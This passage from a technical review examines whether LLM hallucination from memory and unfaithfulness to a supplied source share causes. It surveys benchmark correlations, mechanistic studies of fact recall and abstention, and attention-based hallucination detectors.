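Hong and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. For Mistral-7B, the developer's instruction-tuned version gained 4.6 points in faithfulness and lost 4.7 in factuality. They suggest a trade-off between the two, but their other results give it only limited support, because both scores moved in the same direction in four of the seven comparisons. OpenHermes, another fine-tuned version of the same Mistral model, gained 5.3 points in faithfulness and 2.0 in factuality.

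The scores are weak measures of either failure. The leaderboard grades summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, so an accurate summary in different words can score lower than a near-copy with one wrong name. The faithfulness average also includes tests of whether models follow formatting instructions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that requires an exact match with the reference answer, SOLAR-10.7B scored 0.01 and Orca-2-13B scored 0.00, although both were among the best models at checking facts. Those scores probably reflect badly formatted answers more than poor reading comprehension.

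Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, measured the two failures more directly. They broke each response into separate facts and checked every fact in the summaries against the news article. The 14 models wrote biographies from memory, and the researchers checked every fact in those against an outside reference.

| Model | Unsupported facts in summaries | Unsupported facts in biographies |
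|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 13% |
| Llama-2 13B | 3% | 51% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4% | 33% |
| OLMo 7B | 9% | 62% |
| RedPajama 7B | 46% | 69% |
| Alpaca 7B | 70% | 61% |

Ravichander and colleagues describe performance on biographies as positively but imperfectly related to performance on other tasks. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between rates of unsupported facts in summaries and in biographies is about 0.79. That is strong evidence that models that do worse on one task tend to do worse on the other, but the models range widely in ability, from Alpaca, which could hardly summarize an article, to GPT-4. Among the nine models with at most 6% unsupported facts in their summaries, the rank correlation falls to about 0.56. These nine differ by no more than four percentage points on summaries, while the automatic checker disagreed with human judgement on 9% of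 sampled facts.

So the link looks strong when models differ greatly in ability and weaker when they are more alike. General ability could explain this pattern if it affects performance on both tasks. But any real link would also look weaker among similar models, because measurement error would make up more of the variation in their scores.

Ravichander and colleagues also examined which errors the better summarizers make, and this evidence does not depend on correlations. Of 100 unsupported statements, 83 misrepresented something in the article and 17 added outside information. OLMo 7B produced 11 of those 17. In the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020, additions were far more common than distortions. If this shift is general, most unsupported statements in summaries are now distortions, which resemble inventing a fact from memory less than additions do. The shift may not extend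 to every task that uses a source. When Ravichander and colleagues asked models to simplify a text, about half of the unsupported statements they checked added new information.

### How closely two closed-book tests agree

A weak correlation between memory and document tests is informative only if two tests of the same failure correlate more strongly. HalluLens provides a baseline because its new tests all concern closed-book answers. Bang and colleagues gave 13 models 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia, then asked for paragraph-length answers to 250 other prompts. When the models are ranked by the share of attempted short questions they got wrong, and again by the share of unsupported claims in their long answers, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.62. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, ranked 11th on the short questions but 6th on the long answers.

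So even two tests of fabrication agree only moderately when their formats differ. The FACTS tests also differ in format, since one requires a name or a date and the other a long answer about a document. That difference, rather than the presence or absence of a source, could partly explain why their correlation is weak.

HalluLens also shows how much closed-book results depend on whether errors are counted as a share of attempted questions or of all questions. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o were wrong in similar shares of their attempts, 48% and 45%. But Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to about 43%.

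In another HalluLens test, Bang and colleagues asked the models about invented things, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong or a plant with a made-up Latin name. Llama-3.1-8B treated them as real 13% of the time and GPT-4o 42% of the time. This gap is consistent with the models' rates over all questions, but not with their near-tie over the questions they attempted.

Bang and colleagues took their document results from other benchmarks, including the summarization leaderboard of the company Vectara, rather than running new tests. On that leaderboard, GPT-4o had unsupported content in 1.5% of its summaries and Llama-3.1-405B in 3.9%. The order was reversed on short questions answered from memory, where Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in 27% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 45%. Only four models have figures on both tests, too few for a useful correlation.

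### Abstaining with and without a source

The document test in FACTS contains only requests the document can satisfy, so it gives a model little reason to abstain. It can't test the scoring account's main prediction, that models which guess when their memory fails will also guess when a source is insufficient.

In August 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* ran a more direct test, putting 3,000 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 5 Sonnet. Three quarters were closed-book questions about made-up people and things, events after the model's training, or obscure facts. The rest came with a short document in which "REDACTED" replaced the answer. A combined score rewarded models for abstaining or hedging, for avoiding false answers, and for stating confidence that matched their accuracy.

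Scores on the three closed-book groups correlated strongly with one another, at 0.82 to 0.95, but their correlations with the document group ranged from −0.21 to 0.02. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked 10th on made-up people and things but 1st on redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked 1st on made-up people and things and 11th on redacted documents. Unlike the FACTS comparison, this one used similar short questions and the same scoring for both tasks, so differences in format are less likely to explain the weak correlations between them.

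However, the redacted documents were probably too easy. In a follow-up on 259 of them, the models withheld an answer 96.6% of the time, which left few failures to distinguish the models by. The word "REDACTED" also marked where the answer was missing, which real documents don't do. The automatic classifier agreed only moderately with human coders and understated how often models abstained. Even without these problems, testing only 14 models leaves wide uncertainty. The interval for obscure facts and redacted documents runs from −0.59 to 0.39.

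When the researchers put the missing values back, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time, and none made more than five errors. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but ranked 12th of 14 on the overall score, mainly because it answered many questions it should have declined. A model can therefore copy values correctly from a short document and still invent one when it is missing. But the models made too few errors on the reading task to show whether those errors correlate with fabrication.

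The search part of FACTS suggests the opposite. It has 1,884 questions, many of which require several searches, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. All models use the same search tool, and a grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models that leave more questions unattempted with search also tend to leave more unattempted from memory. The correlation across the 15 models, also newly calculated from the published tables, is 0.67, above the 0.51 threshold. It rises to 0.72 without GPT-5 mini, the most extreme case.

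That result supports part of the scoring account, because a model's readiness to abstain seems to carry over from one task to another. But it can also change between tasks. GPT-5 mini did not attempt 68% of questions when answering from memory and 23% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 5% to 22%. The two question sets differ, so search may not be the only cause.

The search test also cannot isolate how a model handles an insufficient source. A wrong answer may come from a failed search, a misread page or a guess from memory, and the published scores do not separate these causes. Search accuracy correlates at about 0.5 with closed-book accuracy but only about 0.2 with accuracy on the document test. Knowing more may help a model choose what to search for, or let it fill gaps from memory when the search finds nothing useful.

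## Inside the model: recalling a fact without a source

To find out whether the two failures share an internal cause, researchers have to trace what a model computes while it answers, because benchmark scores cannot show this. Closed-book recall is the simpler case because the answer can only come from the weights.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out the standard account of how a model recalls a fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and gave each about 1,200 prompts that it could complete correctly. Their main example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple".

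Inside a model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates by addition:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the parts simply add up, researchers can delete one and measure what changes.

First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject, Beats Music, to the vector of the name's last token, "Music". Geva and colleagues listed the 50 words that each such vector pointed to most strongly. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half the words on these lists appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Deleting the output of the early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while deleting attention output cut it by less than 30%.

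Attention then carries the relation, "is owned", to the last token, "by", where the model makes its prediction. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the owner from everything the "Music" vector now holds. Across the test prompts, blocking attention from the last token to the subject at this stage cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Extraction singles out the answer, which ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words in the subject's vector, but first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it. GPT-2 had at least one such attention layer for 68% of the prompts.

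Later studies complicate each step. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but finds that early attention layers matter more in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models produce the answer by adding together partial contributions from several mechanisms.

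Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers needed to retrieve a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed some layers the activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a different set of layers could also retrieve the fact, although it is unclear whether the models normally use these alternatives. A fact is therefore not stored in a single place, and the failure of a single part would not explain every fabrication.

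### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined what differs when a model has nothing to recall. They tested Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

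They examined the vectors with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Because only a few are active at a time, many correspond to something a person can name.

In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The main known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the main unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

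To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the vectors of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B (steering) and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally abstained on some of the questions, but with the unknown-entity feature added it abstained on nearly all of them, in every category. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model abstain much less often. Adding the known-entity feature made it abstain slightly less often, and in one example led it to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

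The features also affect recall itself. Attention heads that extract facts attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names. The same signal may therefore influence both whether a model answers and whether it can find the fact.

However, the steering was very strong, with additions about twice as long as the vector itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect of the unknown-entity feature and then tested both features at strengths that occur in ordinary prompts. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and calculated

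share transferred = increase in abstention after copying / normal gap in abstention between the two questions

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying a feature raises the first figure to 15%, it has transferred 5 of the 50 percentage points, or 10% of the gap. In the experiment, copying either feature transferred only a small fraction of the gap. The method can detect such effects, because it found one for a different direction that controls refusals of instructions. The published features can therefore control abstention, but on their own they explain little of the normal difference between known and unknown names. Che and Li also tested broader directions, based on the average difference between the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value in had a strong effect and taking it out had a weak one. Gemma showed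 roughly the reverse.

### Recognizing a name does not guarantee abstention

A newer model responds similarly to steering. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B from questions about Polish athletes. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it the other way lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up their biographies. These additions were about 39% and 13% of the length of the vector they were added to, much smaller than in the original study. Random additions of equal size never produced a refusal and often garbled the text. But each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka applied the push at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to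 decide whether to answer.

Three other models in the study, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never abstained in 1,600 answers each. Yet their activations contained information about which names were real. Brzezinka trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate real names from invented ones, and its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 in these three models. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Gemma did abstain, but on only 3% of answers about cities, compared with 52% to 64% of answers about real people. A familiarity signal is evidently not enough unless training also connects it to abstention.

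Larger models are not necessarily better at handling unfamiliar names either. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models on coding requests that they should reject. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was slightly better than the smaller one at rejecting tasks that are impossible in theory. But when a request used a plausible name for something that doesn't exist, the larger model hallucinated 80% of the time and the smaller one 79%. These tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot show whether the larger model failed to recognize that the names were unfamiliar or did recognize this and answered anyway.

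### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such signals interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they could then map which features activate or suppress others to produce the next token. Because the map describes the substitute, they checked it by changing features in the original model.

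Their first example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it replied with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this apology. Features that are active in almost any chat switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features increase the group's activity further.

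For Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question about | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
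| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Not enough to make it decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly weaken "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy case is a natural fabrication. The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field. Some of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default of declining to answer even though it couldn't recall a paper he had written. Once it had started to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess.

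The third row of the table does not fit the account, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from those successes. The maps treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot show how familiarity changes attention, which Ferrando and colleagues found to be one of familiarity's main effects. It is also impossible to tell from a single misattributed paper how many fabrications arise this way.

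### Models that answer by default

Smaller models seem to work differently. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after its training. The model abstained on 147, all about events after its training. It never abstained on the obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also searched for a feature specific to fabrication and found none, which suggests that this model answers whether or not it has the fact.

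Kazei could make Qwen begin every response with the opening words of a refusal by pushing its activations along one direction, but only about a third of these responses went on to decline. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals just as often. In Gemma 2 2B, a strong push turned 87% of responses into full refusals. Pushing Qwen the opposite way turned most of its refusals into fabrications but left its correct answers intact. So the direction controls whether Qwen starts to decline without changing the facts it can recall.

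Nguyen and colleagues also found a tendency to answer in the ten models whose choice between answering and abstaining they traced. They compared each model's preferences just before it wrote its first token:

margin = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer, and the margin's sign predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Each attention head and feed-forward layer raises or lowers the margin. Components that raised it tended to act in earlier layers, while those that lowered it acted later and were often too weak to make it negative. On average, the models still preferred to answer 27% of unanswerable questions. Making the components that favoured abstention up to 1,000 times stronger barely changed this share.

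In Haiku, a familiar name appears to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, while in these models a late signal to abstain fails to stop an answer already under way. The difference may come from training, since developers vary in how much they teach a model to decline, or from the methods, which measure different things. In both accounts, the model fabricates because the signal to abstain is too weak, regardless of why it lacks the answer.

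### Missing facts and failed recall

A model may lack an answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but cannot produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that models often answer wrongly even when the right answer is in their weights. Different models made these errors on different questions, so researchers have to sort errors by cause separately for each model.

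*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) links a similar division to the steps of recall. In some errors, the early layers fail to add the right information about the subject. In others, they add it, but later layers select something else, often because the subject has a stronger association with the wrong answer. The models were less certain when the information was missing. When the error came from selection, small changes to the input were more likely to change the answer, presumably because the right information was already available.

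A model can store a fact and still have great difficulty producing it. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures how well three models with public weights separate right answers from wrong ones, both internally and in their output. On average, they did this 40% better internally. For some questions, a model separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly internally but never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

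Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extended the comparison to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without looking inside them. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to the point where the answer appears, then tested whether it could complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its attempts. They counted the fact as known if the model answered each of four ordinary questions correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions reversed the fact by asking, for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

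By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Reasoning reduced these failures to 11–12%. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but not known, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Obscurity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 85% of those it had stored. For the least-viewed pages, it had stored 94.5% and directly recalled 63% of those.

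The definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success in two tasks but as known only after four successes out of four. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, so models have probably stored much less about private individuals or local events. Smaller models do lack many facts, and Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Still, when the strongest models seem not to know a fact, they have often stored it but failed to recall it. The once-seen argument does not predict these errors, because it concerns facts missing from the training data.

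The familiarity signal could also be misleading when recall fails, because a model may recognize a name but be unable to produce the fact it needs. The Karpathy error might be an example. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to missing knowledge, but the model may have stored the title of one of his papers and failed to retrieve it.

### What can also happen with a source

Nothing in this account requires a source. A name in the question is enough to start recall, and a chat about an unfamiliar name is enough to activate Haiku's "can't answer" features. But adding a source would not necessarily stop these processes, because a model applies the same layers to names in a document as to names in a question. When a user supplies the text that places the 2024 Games on Mars, the recall pathway could still produce "Paris", which would compete with the answer the model copies from the text.

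The familiarity signal could also affect answers when a source is present. Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity feature responds to names in ordinary statements, such as "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men", as well as in questions. If a document about a famous person omits the detail a user wants, recognizing the name might keep the model from declining to answer, as it seems to have done with Karpathy. If so, models should answer despite an insufficient source more often when the subject is famous. None of the experiments above tests this, because none varies both the fame of the subject and the presence of a source.

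The evidence is more direct for the choice to answer or abstain, which Nguyen and colleagues traced both with and without a passage. But a circuit that covers both settings could still contain components that matter in only one. Also, nobody can definitively answer the questions they asked without a passage, and a model may respond differently to those than to a question about an obscure fact it lacks.

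Calderon and colleagues' storage test shows another overlap. A passage that stops just before the answer is an insufficient source, yet it helped models produce facts they could not recall from an ordinary question. Related text can therefore improve recall even when it doesn't contain the answer. But if the user has told the model to rely only on the document, the recalled fact is an unsupported addition.

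The account explains least when the source contains the answer and the model misreads it. Success then depends on how the model copies from the text. The model doesn't need to have stored the fact, and a weak abstention signal doesn't cause the error.

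## Inside the model: using a source, and departing from it

When a document contains the answer, a model doesn't need to have stored the fact, but it must find the right words, sometimes among thousands, and copy them into its response. Attention heads do most of this finding and copying, and a small group of them seems to specialize in it.

### Heads that copy from the page

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text (the haystack), then asked a question that only the hidden sentence could answer. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model wrote its answer, they recorded which input tokens each head attended to. A head copies a token if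 the input token it attends to most belongs to the needle and is also the token the model writes next. Each head then gets a score:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths and 10 positions in the text.

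In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of versions trained further from it, so pretraining apparently creates these heads and later training changes them little. Researchers still use the score. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), for example, builds on it to improve how models handle long texts.

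To check that the heads matter, Wu and colleagues switched them off. Masking the 50 strongest, about 5% of all heads, pushed every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest few masked, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With more masked, it recommended the beach or the Golden Gate Bridge, which are plausible suggestions for San Francisco but weren't in the needle. Once copying failed, the model answered much as it might have with no document.

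Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on more ordinary tasks. On questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data, masking retrieval heads cut its F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On three standard benchmarks, masking retrieval heads hardly affected the results when the model had to answer immediately, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its using stored knowledge. When it reasoned step by step, and so had to keep referring back to the question, masking them lowered its scores sharply.

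This suggests that the two failures can have separate causes, since damage to the copying heads harms answers from a document but doesn't seem to harm answers from memory. But the benchmarks are a poor measure of closed-book recall, because they include school maths problems and multi-step questions, and their scores don't separate fabrications from other wrong answers.

### When the page and memory disagree

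When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has two candidate answers, one in the passage and one in its weights. Early work on the competition between them used small research models and a single false sentence. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired every country with every wrong capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the real capital if the country appeared often in its training data.

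Because each head simply adds its output to the model's internal vector, Yu and colleagues could calculate which answer each head favours:

push towards the page = score the head adds to "London" − score it adds to "Warsaw"

One head in layer 15 pushed strongly towards the remembered capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 reversed this push, and the share of answers taken from the page rose from 26% to 86.2%, while the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Making the model rely more on memory was harder, as strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only to 50%.

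This change seems to switch the model between memory and source, but it may do so only for geography, since the head mostly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a broader set of facts, such as which company created a computer chip, the model gave fewer answers from memory and from the source, and more invalid ones.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found groups of attention heads that carried over better to other facts. They first blocked parts of the input in GPT-2 XL, using sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome". When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less likely. So the false sentence also helped the model recall the true answer, because a name in a document can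 start recall just as a name in a question can.

In the later layers, some heads extract the remembered answer and others extract the one in the source. Jin and colleagues found that removing the heads that worked against the remembered answer raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Removing the heads that worked against the source's answer raised the share of answers from the source from 50.3% to 88.8%. They had located the heads using only capitals, yet removing them also changed answers about official languages and continents. The effect varied a lot. For continents, answers from the source rose from 69.1% to 99.4% in Llama-2-7B but only from 58.5% to 66.7% in GPT-2 XL.

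The form of the source mattered too. Llama-2-7B followed a one-sentence source 53.7% of the time, but only 4.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the false claims as short documents. Instructing the model to use the source raised the rate to 96.6% for single sentences but did not help with documents (2.2%). Removing heads raised both rates, to 97.4% for single sentences and 73.4% for documents.

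These results are out of date as a measure of how often models answer from memory rather than from the source. The older models followed a false sentence about half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it more than 97% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Current models may still have competing heads, but the heads' roles may not be fixed, since later reports found that heads can switch between promoting the remembered answer and promoting the source's answer when the degree of conflict changes. Ordinary documents also rarely contradict what a model has learned about capital cities.

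### Two scores for everyday errors

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied errors that models made on inputs that weren't designed to cause them. They scored Llama-2-7B-chat's responses in RAGTruth, the collection in which people marked unsupported spans, once for the model's use of the source and once for its use of parametric knowledge.

Each attention head has a source score. For each token in the response, Sun and colleagues find the 10% of source tokens that the head attends to most and average their final-layer vectors to get *e*. They then compare *e* with the response token's own final-layer vector *x*:

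source score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖)

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means the model is writing something close in meaning to the text the head attends to.

Each feed-forward layer has a memory score. Applying the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer gives a rough prediction of the next token at that point. Call the prediction just before the feed-forward layer *q*₁, the one just after it *q*₂, and their average *m*. Then

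memory score = ½ KL(*q*₁ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q*₂ ‖ *m*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If "Mars" leads before the layer and "Paris" leads after it, the score is high. If the layer leaves the prediction unchanged, the score is 0. Sun and colleagues average both scores over all the tokens in a response.

Responses with hallucinations had lower source scores than truthful ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, and higher memory scores in the later feed-forward layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Sun and colleagues identified the copying heads from their weights instead of a needle test. They conclude that the feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge while the copying heads pass on too little of the source.

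However, the copying heads usually attended to the right part of the document. Sun and colleagues split each document into passages and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had attended to the relevant one while writing a hallucination. The model had done so in 77.5% of cases. In those cases, the information was lost between the attention step and the output.

To test for causation, they replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately made five of the suspect feed-forward layers ten times stronger. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to neighbouring components did, so these parts matter for staying with the source. But a tenfold increase is drastic, and breaking a correct response this way doesn't show that natural errors have the same cause.

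### How well the scores detect and reduce errors

ReDeEP flags hallucinations by adding up the memory scores of selected layers and subtracting the source scores of selected heads, with a weight on each. The table gives AUROC for the version that scores short passages instead of single tokens. Dolly is a second set of tasks, including summarization and question answering, with accurate documents.

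| Model and test set | Memory score alone | Source score alone | Both | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

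Using both scores always helps, but on RAGTruth most of the performance comes from the source score, and the gain over the best competing method is small. If stored knowledge were the main cause of these errors, one might have expected the memory score to do better than 0.61 to 0.66.

Sun and colleagues also intervened in the model whenever the combined score for a token crossed a threshold, amplifying the copying heads (fivefold on RAGTruth) and weakening the feed-forward layers (to a fifth). After having GPT-4o compare pairs of answers, they conclude that the change reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". Since they changed both components at once, we can't tell whether reducing the use of memory helped or whether stronger copying would have been enough.

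The names of the scores suggest more than the scores measure. The memory score rises with any change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, including a change towards the word on the page. The source score compares the model's output with the source, so a low value may show only that the output has departed from the source, not why. The choice of components is also unstable. The best setting used anywhere from one feed-forward layer to 30, depending on the model, test set and version of the method, which is hard to reconcile with a few late layers being responsible.

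Sun and colleagues also compared hallucinations where the model did not know the answer with truthful responses where it could have answered correctly without the document. Memory scores were higher in the hallucinations, where the feed-forward layers were adding something other than the correct answer from memory. The model seems to have been filling a gap, as it does in closed-book fabrication, more than overriding the document with what it knew.

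### Attention as a warning sign

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, detect unfaithful text from attention alone. At each step, they calculate a head's average attention per token to the source, *A*(source), and to the response so far, *A*(new):

lookback ratio = *A*(source) / (*A*(source) + *A*(new))

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 1,000-token article and 40% to the 50 tokens already written. The averages per token are 0.0006 and 0.008, so the ratio is about 0.07. The detector has to learn what is normal for each head, because a low ratio like this is not a warning by itself.

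Chuang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4o marked the errors in the model's summaries and in its answers to questions about documents. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 when trained on the answers and tested on the summaries, and 0.82 the other way round. Those figures are for spans that GPT-4o had already marked out. The AUROC fell to 0.66 when the classifier had to judge running text eight tokens at a time, as it would in practice. Using it to choose between possible continuations still cut unfaithful summaries from 510 to 414 per 1,000.

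In some attention heads, more attention to the source went with faithful text, but in others it went with hallucination. A classifier restricted to 100 heads of one kind scored only 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for one using the 100 most informative heads of both kinds. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the heads where more attention went with hallucination help keep the response consistent with itself. Faithful writing therefore can't be just a matter of attending to the source as much as possible.

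In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the ratios for heads in matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so this low correlation doesn't mean that the two models work differently. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector that ignores the numbering and tested it across 16 models. On models it had not seen in training, it detected hallucinations better than every method they compared it with. The detector also uses token probabilities, so its performance may not come from attention alone, but the result suggests that the signs of hallucination are similar across models even when they appear in different heads.

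Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid choosing heads or layers altogether. They criticize ReDeEP for showing that its scores are related to hallucination without checking that they measure use of the source or of memory. To measure use of the source, they replace the document with random, irrelevant ones and see how far the predicted next token changes:

source use = distance between predictions with the real document and with random ones

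To measure use of memory, they look at how late in the layers the model settles on its next token:

memory use = Σ *l* × (1 − min(*p*ₗ/*p*, 1)) / Σ (*l*/*H*ₗ)

Here *p* is the final probability of the model's top choice, *p*ₗ is the probability that layer *l* would give that choice, and *H*ₗ is the uncertainty (entropy) of that layer's prediction. The sums run over all layers except the last. The score is low when the model reaches its choice early and high when its prediction changes in late layers.

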